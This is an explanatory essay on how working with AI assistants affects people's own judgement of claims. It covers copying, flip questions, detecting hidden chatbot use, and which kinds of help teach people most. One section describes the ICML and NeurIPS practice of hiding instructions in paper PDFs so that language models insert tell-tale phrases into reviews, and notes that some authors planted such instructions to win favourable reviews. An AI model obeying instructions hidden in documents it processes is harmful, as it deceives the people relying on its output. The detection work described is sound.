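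Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's greater willingness to answer can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what people could know at the time. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who had no idea of the answer but thought the AI was 70% likely to be right would expect to gain 4 cents by copying it. Such people were wrong about the AI, but they may have known that they didn't know the answer themselves.

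Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with the AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often. The researchers didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so we don't know how those who rejected the advice came to reject it.

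Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an assistant that is usually right. If it did, much of the change would be welcome, since people would be replacing ignorance with right answers. Withholding judgement about the sports drink also differs from saying "I don't know", because it is a conclusion about the evidence.

### Sources opened, time spent, reasons given

Accuracy can show that people separate right advice from wrong, but not how they do it. Someone who knows which topics a chatbot is bad at could reject many of its errors without looking at the evidence for any claim. So researchers also record what people do before they answer.

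In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers logged whether people opened links supplied by the AI or searched the web themselves, and also asked them which sources they had used. A search is better evidence of independent checking than a click on one of the AI's links, but neither proves that the person understood the page. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people followed wrong automated advice even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong, which researchers call *looking but not seeing*. People who looked up more still made fewer such errors on average, so opening a source is a useful but unreliable sign of checking.

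Time is harder to interpret, because someone who takes three minutes may be reading slowly, reading carefully or away from the screen. Sometimes the experiment also sets a minimum time. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people couldn't confirm that they had reviewed an AI's response until 20 seconds had passed, so even someone who read nothing would have spent at least 20 seconds on the page. The researchers sensibly recorded time on the next page separately, since it had no minimum.

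Different measures can also give conflicting results. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated system, one group learned that the system could make errors. These people spent about two minutes on one level of the applicants' information, compared with nearly four in the control group, but they clicked slightly more and spent longer on the more detailed view at that level. Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude that the warning had made people more careful or less careful.

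A lack of activity is often more informative than activity. If someone accepts a verdict two seconds after a page-long description of an unfamiliar trial appears, they can't have checked the evidence, but spending two minutes on the page wouldn't show that they had. Trattner suggests using a minimum time for the limited purpose of identifying guesses. Even this can fail with experts, who may recognise a familiar error at a glance.

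Written reasons don't prove that people judged for themselves, because an assistant usually gives a reason with its verdict and people can copy both. Researchers could test for copying by having the assistant give a right verdict with a wrong reason. It might correctly say that the evidence on the sports drink is insufficient, but give the trial's length as the reason when the real problem is that the trial tested only athletes. Someone who repeats the point about length has probably copied it, while someone who mentions the athletes has looked at the evidence. People can also accept a verdict first and think of a reason afterwards, so even a good reason may not be what led them to the verdict.

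### A question the verdict doesn't answer

Trattner proposes changing the task so that copying the verdict isn't enough. After reading about the sports drink, people see several changes to how the trial was done, each of which leaves its findings the same. They have to say which change would alter the conclusion:

- the trial tested adults who don't exercise regularly
- the trial tested younger trained athletes
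- the trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight
- the trial measured performance by cycling instead of running

The answer is the first change, because it would make the people in the trial match the people in the claim, so the evidence would support the claim. Knowing that the assistant said "insufficient evidence" isn't enough to work this out; the person has to ask whether the trial included the right people. Trattner calls this a *flip question* and calls such tasks *check-requiring*, while a task that people can complete from a correct verdict is *copyable*.

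Wrong answers can also show which rule someone was trying to apply. Someone who chooses the younger athletes has noticed that it matters who took part but has misapplied the rule. Someone who chooses ten weeks is probably thinking of a different rule. Trattner defines a *check* as a genuine attempt to apply the relevant rule, which includes failed attempts but excludes copied right answers.

With four options, people who guess at random will be right a quarter of the time. If 70% of a group answer correctly, and everyone who didn't work out the answer guessed at random, then about 60% worked it out and a quarter of the other 40% guessed correctly.

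The question also prompts the thinking it is meant to detect. If Anna knows that a flip question follows every claim, she will look at who took part in each trial, and her answers will show that she can check the evidence when she has to, but not whether she would do so in her normal work. Researchers could instead ask flip questions after a few randomly chosen claims, once she has submitted her verdict and can no longer see the evidence. Her answers would then depend partly on her memory, and after one or two of these questions she would start to expect them.

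The flip question also takes more work when the assistant's verdict was wrong, because the person first has to discover the error. If the verdict was right, they can accept it and look only for the feature that would change it. Trattner suggests asking everyone for their own verdict before the flip question, which makes the two situations more alike, but people can still copy the assistant's verdict.

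A flip question also stops being copy-proof if the assistant gives more than its verdict. Any modern chatbot could answer a flip question pasted into it, so researchers have to restrict the assistant and prevent secret use of another one. Trattner has explored the idea only in simulations so far, and his proposed method for estimating how often people checked, based on their behaviour, still needs validation.

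### When copying is sensible

Copying is sometimes the right choice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an assistant is more accurate than a person and its errors follow no pattern the person could detect, the person should always follow it. They cite an example from earlier work in which an automated system is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, so overriding the system would nearly always be a mistake. Shaw and Nave, who call uncritical copying *cognitive surrender*, also accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

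Copying becomes a problem when an organisation counts the person's verdict as a second opinion. Suppose someone agrees with the assistant about one of the 100 claims. How likely are they both to be right?

| Who agrees with the assistant | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|
| Someone who always copies | 80% |
| Anna | 83% |
| Ben | 87% |
| An equally good judge who never sees the assistant's verdict | 94% |

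The last row assumes that this judge's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. Approval from someone who always copies adds nothing to the assistant's own 80% accuracy, and Anna's adds very little. If a company treats her approval as an independent check, it will expect about 6% of the approved verdicts to be wrong, when the real figure is about 17%.

Anna judges for herself less often, but her disagreement is as informative as Ben's or the independent judge's. When any of the three disagrees with the assistant, the chance that the assistant is right falls to 50%, because in this example Anna and Ben disagree only when they have judged for themselves.

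Trattner describes copying a verdict as only nominal participation in judging. Copying becomes a problem when the verdict is recorded as the reviewer's own judgement. An organisation could let reviewers mark a verdict as "accepted on the assistant's word", then count it as the assistant's opinion alone and send the important cases to someone else. Reviewers could still defer where that makes sense, but the labels would be accurate only if they knew when they had deferred, and Shaw and Nave warn that they may not. Occasionally planting an error would help the organisation find out how far to trust the verdicts that reviewers call their own.

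## How can hidden use of an assistant be detected?

A test of unaided judgement works only if people don't use AI, but when they take the test at home, researchers can't see whether they have a chatbot open in another window. Suppose the people in one group would get 60% of claims right on their own, but 10% of them secretly copy from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The group will average 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90, or 63%. Those 3 extra points are as large as the smallest effect that Trattner's protocol is designed to detect.

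Hidden use mainly distorts the comparison between groups when it is more common in one group than another. People who have just spent weeks with an assistant may be more willing to open one than people who practised without it, and their hidden use would then look like lasting skill. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that online workers who often used language models were about 19 percentage points more likely to use one for a paid summarising task. This makes unequal hidden use a realistic worry, though it doesn't show that practice with an assistant creates the habit, because these workers had chosen to use AI often.

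### AI verdicts in the answer key

Hidden use can also corrupt the ground truth, because researchers often take the majority view of several paid raters as the right answer. If the raters copied from an AI, an AI scored against their labels will look better than it is.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with openly shown suggestions. Online workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others didn't. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against the majority labels from each group, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

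The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. People working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen the suggestions applied it to 19. Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so some suggestions may have been improvements. But labels from people who saw the suggestions can't show how well GPT-4 agrees with people who judge for themselves, and when raters copy secretly, the researcher doesn't know that the labels have this problem.

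### Two phrases in every paper

The largest documented attempt to catch hidden use was at ICML, a machine-learning conference whose peer reviewers judge whether papers are sound. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies the organisers offered reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* exempted incidental use, such as in spelling checkers, from Policy A's ban. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

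The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, asking for two particular phrases to be included in the review. A person reading the paper wouldn't see the instruction, but a language model given the file would. The organisers flagged any review under Policy A that contained both phrases, and a person checked that the reviewer hadn't just been commenting on the hidden text.

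They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and deleted them. For 51 people, the flags covered more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed these people from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The organisers rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. (The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.)

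### Why the phrases have to be random

The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. That gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion.

The chance of wrongly accusing somebody is higher, because there are many reviews and each may contain several of the listed phrases. Suppose every reviewer happened to use six of the phrases in their own writing. Six phrases make 15 pairs, so the chance that a review contains the pair drawn for its paper is 15 in 14.4 billion, or about one in a billion. Across roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 12,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the actual figure for the reviews under Policy A at 1 in 10,000.

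The method builds on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Software that looks for an AI-like writing style will repeatedly and wrongly flag a person who naturally writes that way. Random phrases avoid this because they are chosen independently of how anyone writes.

Rao and colleagues also had to limit false accusations across thousands of reviews at once. In their most successful version, they used hidden text to request one invented citation, such as "Smith et al. (2019)", drawn from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. Suppose the organisers of a conference with 10,000 reviews will accept a 1% chance of making at least one false accusation. The usual Bonferroni correction divides that 1% equally among the reviews, so each is allowed a one-in-a-million chance. But the probability of matching one citation by chance is about 1 in 110,000, which is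 too high for the test to flag any review.

Their alternative is to count how often any of the candidate citations appears in all the reviews, before looking up which citation belongs to which paper. The chance of a false accusation is at most that count divided by the number of candidates. In 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the count was about 320 with 109,989 candidates, so the chance was at most about 0.3%. That is below 1%, so the organisers could act on every match. If the count were too high, they would first drop some reviews or candidates from the check.

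To test this, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing the hidden citations into the real ones. With the limit set at 1%, the method flagged all 100 and none of the others. When the hidden instruction was instead to use one of 1,200 ordinary opening phrases, the method caught only 6 of the 100. Human reviewers also used some of those phrases, so the researchers had to drop many reviews.

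### What a flag proves

A match is very strong evidence that a language model processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer formed no judgement. A reviewer who read the paper closely, decided that the experiments were too weak, and asked an AI to write that up would get the same flag as one who pasted in the AI's whole opinion without reading the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions.

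The count of 506 reviewers is also a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people could get round the check, that models sometimes ignored the hidden instruction, and that the check may have caught only the most careless copying. In an anonymous survey after the conference, with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under Policy A said they had used a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The conference had over 17,000 reviewers, so even if only a quarter of them were under Policy A, the 506 would be at most about 12% of that group. The people who answered the survey may not be typical, and some may have used AI only to understand a paper, which would not have put the phrase in their reviews.

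Dudík also reports a randomised comparison of the two policies among some of the papers and reviewers. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. This isn't good evidence that AI leaves reviewers' judgement unchanged, because many reviewers under the ban used it anyway. If 22.5% used AI under Policy A and, say, 60% did under Policy B, the groups would differ in use by only 37.5 points, and the comparison would show about three-eighths of AI's real effect on scores. A withdrawal test with much hidden use would understate differences in the same way.

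### Is it a trap?

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, put hidden instructions in the papers for its December 2026 meeting, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had also rejected a paper at first because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. The mistake was understandable, since some authors have tried to get favourable reviews that way, which ICML forbids. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't ask about the text may still do so.

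Sara Atito, an AI researcher, objects that hidden prompts put too much blame on reviewers and leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, replies that the method is feasible and has caught hundreds of people. He also reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of pasted reviews, but this is his own impression, and his role in the effort may have influenced it.

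The complaint about trust seems weaker at ICML, where reviewers chose the policy they broke. The penalty is harder to defend than the detection, because rejecting a reviewer's paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write, and Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper had the same ordinary phrases, the ICML calculation wouldn't apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence of AI use. The committee has declined to discuss the details.

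### How many online participants use AI?

Most withdrawal tests recruit paid participants online, who have less reputation to lose than peer reviewers and can earn more by finishing quickly. The best-known estimate of their AI use dates from June 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on ChatGPT summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the new ones came from a language model. The estimate rests on only 46 summaries by 44 people, so the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. Summarising is also laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so it is especially tempting to hand over.

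A month later, the larger team that included Prolific staff estimated AI use at about 30% on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Directly asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut the figure from 28% to 16%. Of 31 people whom strict checks had identified as AI users, only 11 admitted it.

More recent estimates range from under 1% to over 80%. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI, based mainly on repeated copying and pasting and on participants' own admissions. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. When the researchers asked another 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, they found no suspected users, though a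 drop from 4 to 0 could be chance. Every suspected user on Prolific denied using AI.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study with much lower figures. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies appeared to contain text not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. However, AI completed all of each of those 125 surveys, so they don't show how well the tool detects a person who asks a chatbot about one or two questions. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool.

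Other figures are higher partly because they count something different. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, which could mean only one survey in a hundred. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident AI use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies, but that is the highest share the laboratory saw rather than an average. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a share of researchers rather than of answers, with 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online saying they had noticed AI-generated ones.

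None of these figures comes from a test of judgement. Hidden use could well be more common in a test that pays for each correct verdict, because a chatbot can improve the answers as well as save effort, while in an opinion survey it can only save effort. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that measures both AI use and performance in about 3,000 people. It runs until the end of December 2026.

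### When people only click true or false

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look at whether people agree with each other in ways that an AI's answers can't explain. This approach suits tasks that people answer by clicking, which leave no text to check for hidden phrases or writing style.

Suppose an AI calls 100 claims true, but 20 of them are false. Two people who each judge 80% of the claims correctly, with unrelated mistakes, will give the same verdict on 68% of them. If the researcher compares one person's verdict on one claim with the other's verdict on a different claim, the verdicts will match only about 56% of the time. The score is the difference between these two rates, which is 12 points here because both people are responding to the claims themselves. Someone who copies the AI calls all 100 claims true, so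 they match an honest judge 68% of the time whether the claims are the same or different, and their score is zero.

Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in real data with simulated cheaters. In four labelling tasks, their method gave a randomly chosen honest rater a higher score than a randomly chosen cheater 85% to 94% of the time. This is useful for judging whether a set of labels is trustworthy, but not accurate enough to justify accusing individuals. The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the cheaters.

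The method is less suited to a withdrawal test. The raters in these data answered an average of 73 or about 180 questions each, while a withdrawal test may have only 20 or 30. More seriously, people who had learned good rules from an assistant would agree with its verdicts more often, and the method could misclassify their learning as copying.

### What an online test should report

Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking at the end whether they did, and recording when they copy or paste. The initial request takes almost no effort and may also stop some automated agents. In February 2026, they told three AI browser agents to fill in a version of the survey that asked for answers without AI. Claude and Gemini each completed none of 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed 7 of 30.

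Other signs are less reliable. Suspected AI users took longer on the survey than others (a median of about 10 minutes against 6), so excluding the fastest participants wouldn't remove them. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then useless. People often leave the survey page for innocent reasons, particularly in a withdrawal test that allows web search. In such a test, the record of searches that Trattner suggests would be more informative, provided people consent to it.

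Researchers should report the platform and dates, the exact rule about AI, whether participants earned more for correct answers, and how many people in each group showed each sign of hidden use. They should give the results with and without those people, using an exclusion rule fixed in advance. They can also report a current chatbot's score on the test claims, so readers can estimate how much hidden use could change the results. If the chatbot gets 90% right and people alone get 60%, every 1% of participants who copy everything adds 0.3 points to the average. At the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, copying would add 2.4 points.

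### Testing people under supervision

A supervisor in the room can see whether someone uses AI. For unsupervised participants, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. They also want survey platforms to offer the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. All three methods cost more or intrude more on participants' privacy, and they may change how people behave. When Xu and Malkin first tried their survey in person with 88 students, they didn't see some habits that were common online, such as browsing other websites partway through.

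A study could supervise a randomly chosen half of each group and test the rest at home. In this hypothetical example, the two settings give opposite answers:

| Earlier practice | Tested at home | Tested under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 68% | 62% |
| Without AI | 65% | 64% |

At home, the people who practised with AI seem to have gained 3 points more than the others. Under supervision they are 2 points behind, which suggests that hidden use produced their lead at home. With the spread of scores assumed earlier for a 25-claim test, the study would need about 250 people in each of the four groups to detect this 5-point shift reliably.

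Supervision can hide a loss of effort, because people may try harder when someone is watching. To detect that loss, researchers still need to test people in ordinary conditions and record as fully as possible what help those people used.

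## Which kinds of assistance leave better judges?

In the experiments on claims, people rarely kept a measurable benefit from working with an assistant, but those experiments covered only a few kinds of help. Researchers have compared more kinds on other tasks, where people seem to learn more when the assistant leaves them something to work out than when they can simply take its answer. However, most of this evidence comes from same-day tests, and much of it concerns facts, mathematics or puzzles, which may be a poor guide to how people learn to weigh evidence.

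### Explanations without recommendations

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more fat, fibre, protein or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and every fact came up in three questions about different meals. People answered the first question without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help, which showed whether they had learned the fact.

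The researchers scored progress as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Someone who rises from 50% to 67%, a third of the way to 100%, scores about 0.33. The researchers tested three forms of AI help, each in a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. In every experiment, people also practised some facts without AI. For some of these they learned only whether their answer was right, and for others they also got a short explanation.

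| Help with the second question | Gain on that question | Gain on the third question, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Own answer first, then AI recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, told afterwards whether right | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI, told afterwards whether right and why | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

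All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they were using it. Only people who saw an explanation without a recommendation learned clearly more than people who were just told whether their answers were right, and a replication found the same. Someone who read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to work out which meal to choose. If they were also shown a recommendation, they could ignore the explanation.

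In the second experiment, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, and they still learned no more than from hearing whether they were right. Yet they learned nearly three times as much from the same explanations (0.35 against 0.12) when they were also told whether their answer was right. So making people answer first isn't enough. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read a correction more carefully than optional advice, or take human experts more seriously than an AI. If the first suggestion is right, people will learn less from an assistant when they never find out for certain that they were wrong.

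The AI in these experiments was always right. A session typically took about six minutes, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. People also learned facts, and knowing that avocados are fatty helps with another avocado dish but not with a claim about a clinical trial.

Studies of claims haven't found the same advantage. In the Althea experiment and in Trattner's own study of health claims, people who had seen evidence without a verdict, or before one, later did no better on new claims than people who had been given the verdict straight away. Google DeepMind's evidence-only display made raters more accurate while they had it, but the published results don't show how accurate they were once it was removed. The difference may be that the nutrition explanations stated exactly the fact that the next test required. Evidence about one claim may not help people judge another, in which case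 withholding the verdict won't teach them much.

### Addressing the likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, and she wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for that choice. A *contrastive explanation* compares it with the exercise people are likely to choose by mistake. Many would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted these mistakes with a model of how laypeople had chosen for other characters.

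The analysis covered 628 people. Each made five choices alone, then 14 with one form of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. On the last five choices, adjusted for accuracy on the first five, people who had seen contrastive explanations scored 47%, those who had seen ordinary explanations 39%, and those who had practised without AI 32%. During practice, accuracy was nearly the same with the two kinds of explanation (56% and 58%), so assisted accuracy would not have shown that people learned more from contrastive explanations.

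The difference between 47% and 39% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to an average of 0.4 questions per person, on a test taken straight after practice. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. That group seems to have had no feedback either, and the researchers excluded people with very low accuracy only from the groups with AI. Judging from the published test statistics, about 87 people remained in the group without AI, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others.

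These people learned even though the AI recommended an answer, so a recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. One reason may be that all 14 choices depended on the same three considerations (how hard the exercise is, what it achieves and whether the person would like it), while the nutrition experiments gave people one chance to learn each fact.

Contrastive explanations did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The study's design made this hard to avoid, because the alternative mentioned in the contrastive explanation was also wrong in those cases. Still, an assistant can evidently teach people something without making them less likely to follow its wrong advice while they use it.

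People were also poor judges of which help had taught them most. How competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, and those who learned more enjoyed the task very slightly less. A company that chose a training assistant by its user ratings could easily pick one that teaches less.

A contrastive explanation for the sports drink might read: "Many people would accept this claim because the drink improved performance in a trial. But everyone in the trial was a trained athlete, and the claim is about people who don't train." This resembles the exercise explanations in form, but nobody has tested whether it would help people judge new claims.

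### Answers and hints

The clearest contrast between an assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints comes from high-school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students. Some practised as usual, some with a version of GPT-4 that would solve the problem if asked, and some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

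*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports results relative to students who practised without AI. Students who used the answer-giving version scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and showed no significant difference on the exam. These are relative changes, so if the students without AI had solved 40% of the practice problems, those given answers would have solved about 59% and those given hints about 91%. If the students without AI had then scored 30% on the exam, those who had practised with answers would have scored about 25%.

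According to a Stanford summary of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers think students used the answer-giving version as a "crutch". Students who used the hint-giving version avoided most of the harm but showed no measurable gain, although their practice scores had more than doubled. In Trattner's terms, the hint-giving version had a large Tool-Removal Cost, and its Epistemic Transfer Effect compared with ordinary practice was indistinguishable from zero in this study.

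A workplace assistant seems to have had a more lasting benefit, even though it supplied finished suggestions. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI proposed replies during live conversations. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their productivity gains. He suggests that they learned because they could revise a suggestion and see how the customer reacted. No one has tested this idea directly, but it fits the nutrition experiments, where people learned more from explanations when they also found out whether they had been wrong.

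### What do people leave to the assistant?

Students with an unrestricted chatbot don't always learn less. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, undergraduates who could use ChatGPT were still ahead on an unaided test a week later. Their lead was 5.1 points in the July 2026 discussion paper and 3.9 in another version.

The discussion paper also offers a plausible explanation for the gain. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more reading and searching. The chatbot took over some of the drafting, which the knowledge test didn't measure, and this left more time for learning about the topic. In the mathematics experiment, however, the answer-giving chatbot could take over the skill that the exam tested. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only finds studies for someone judging a health claim could leave them better at weighing studies but worse at finding them, while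 one that also weighs the studies would give them practice at neither.

Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern in 22 estimates from 13 other experiments, where the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains often from AI that acted as a coach. The experiments also differed in subject, age group and kind of test, so the pattern could have other causes.

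Within a single experiment, people who use the same assistant in different ways also end up with different skills. In the coding trial mentioned earlier, from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers who had used AI scored 50% on a later quiz and the others scored 67%. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and the quiz tested them on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

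The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that twelve people had mostly let the AI write or repair their code and averaged about 33%. Another twelve, who had asked it to explain its code or had asked only about concepts, averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI.

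The people who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with, so their scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Suppose they would have averaged 80% without AI and the others 54%, for an overall average of 67%. Then AI lowered the first group's scores by 11 points and the second group's by 21. If both groups would have averaged 67%, asking for explanations fully protected the people who did it. The data are consistent with both possibilities. The researchers also used the quiz results to separate "high-scoring" from "low-scoring" patterns of AI use, and only two people followed the pattern with the highest average, 86%. Anthropic acknowledges in its account that the analysis doesn't establish cause.

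The same problem affects a finding about Liu and colleagues' experiments on fractions and reading. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that most of the later harm fell on people who had asked the assistant for solutions instead of hints. People who were already struggling, or didn't care much about the task, were probably more likely to ask for solutions.

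### A price on hints

One way to avoid the problem is to influence people's behaviour through conditions they don't choose. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people used a list of logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could buy hints, each revealing the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly set a low price for one group and a high price for the other.

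The group with cheap hints bought about twice as many (6.7 against 3.3 per person), though even that difference could be due to chance. In the final phase, without hints, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had hints. The randomized comparison therefore gives some evidence that easy access to help left people slower, but no evidence that it left them less accurate.

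The paper's main conclusion is based on people's own choices about when to use hints. Those who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they bought was unrelated to their improvement. Wu and colleagues describe this as an association. A person who finds the puzzles difficult is likely to ask sooner and improve less, whether or not the hints do any harm. The researchers adjusted for initial performance, but that measure could be based on as few as four puzzles.

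In their earlier experiment, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also varied the size of the hint at random, revealing either one object or three. People who got the bigger hints later did about as well as people who got none, while those who got the smaller hints did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. So giving away less of the answer doesn't necessarily teach more. Neither kind of hint included advice on how to solve a puzzle. For the sports-drink claim, the equivalent would be "the answer isn't *true*", which removes one option and teaches nothing. "Look at who took part in the trial" gives away at least as much, but the person could use it again on other claims.

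### A theory of checking

Trattner proposed Verification Learning Theory in October 2026 to explain when people learn to judge claims by practising with an assistant. It covers training in which a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant follows every claim. The explanation names the rule that decides the claim, for example that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. Its central idea is that people learn such rules mainly by trying to apply them to the evidence, and are less likely to try when they trust the assistant.

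The first equation describes how reliable the assistant seems to the person:

perceived reliability = (*k* × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (*k* + verdicts seen)

Here *k* is the weight the person gives the stated figure, measured in verdicts they have seen. If someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time, gives that figure the weight of five verdicts, and then sees ten right verdicts in a row, the assistant's perceived reliability is (5 × 0.8 + 10) ÷ (5 + 10), or about 93%.

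The second equation gives the chance that the person checks the next claim:

chance of a check = *T* + (1 − *T*) × *h*

*T* is 1 if the task requires a check, as a flip question does, and 0 if the person can copy the verdict. *h* is the chance that someone checks by choice. It falls when the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and rises when the person is more confident in their own judgement.

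Checking a claim leaves a memory trace with a weight of 1, whether or not the check succeeds. Reading the explanation without checking leaves a much weaker trace. The traces fade, but they last longer when practice is spread over several sessions. If the traces for a rule are still strong months later, people are more likely to notice when a new claim calls for that rule.

The theory doesn't fix a formula for *h*, so the next example uses an invented one. Suppose that a person who trusts the assistant completely still checks 10% of claims, and that each point of perceived unreliability adds 2 points. Suppose also that an explanation read without a check leaves a trace of 0.2. After ten verdicts, the next claim would work out like this:

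| Assistant | Perceived reliability | Chance of a check by choice | Average trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said to be always right, ten of ten right | 100% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Said to be 80% right, ten of ten right | 93% | 23% | 0.39 |
| Said to be 80% right, eight of ten right | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Any of these, with a task that requires a check | 80% to 100% | 100% (required) | 1.00 |

### Why a flawless assistant could teach less

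In this example, users remember about twice as much after working with the assistant that makes mistakes as after working with the one that never does. People who know that an assistant is always right have little reason to look at the evidence, so they get less practice at judging it. This is how the theory explains the accuracy paradox mentioned earlier. People would still score higher during practice with the flawless assistant.

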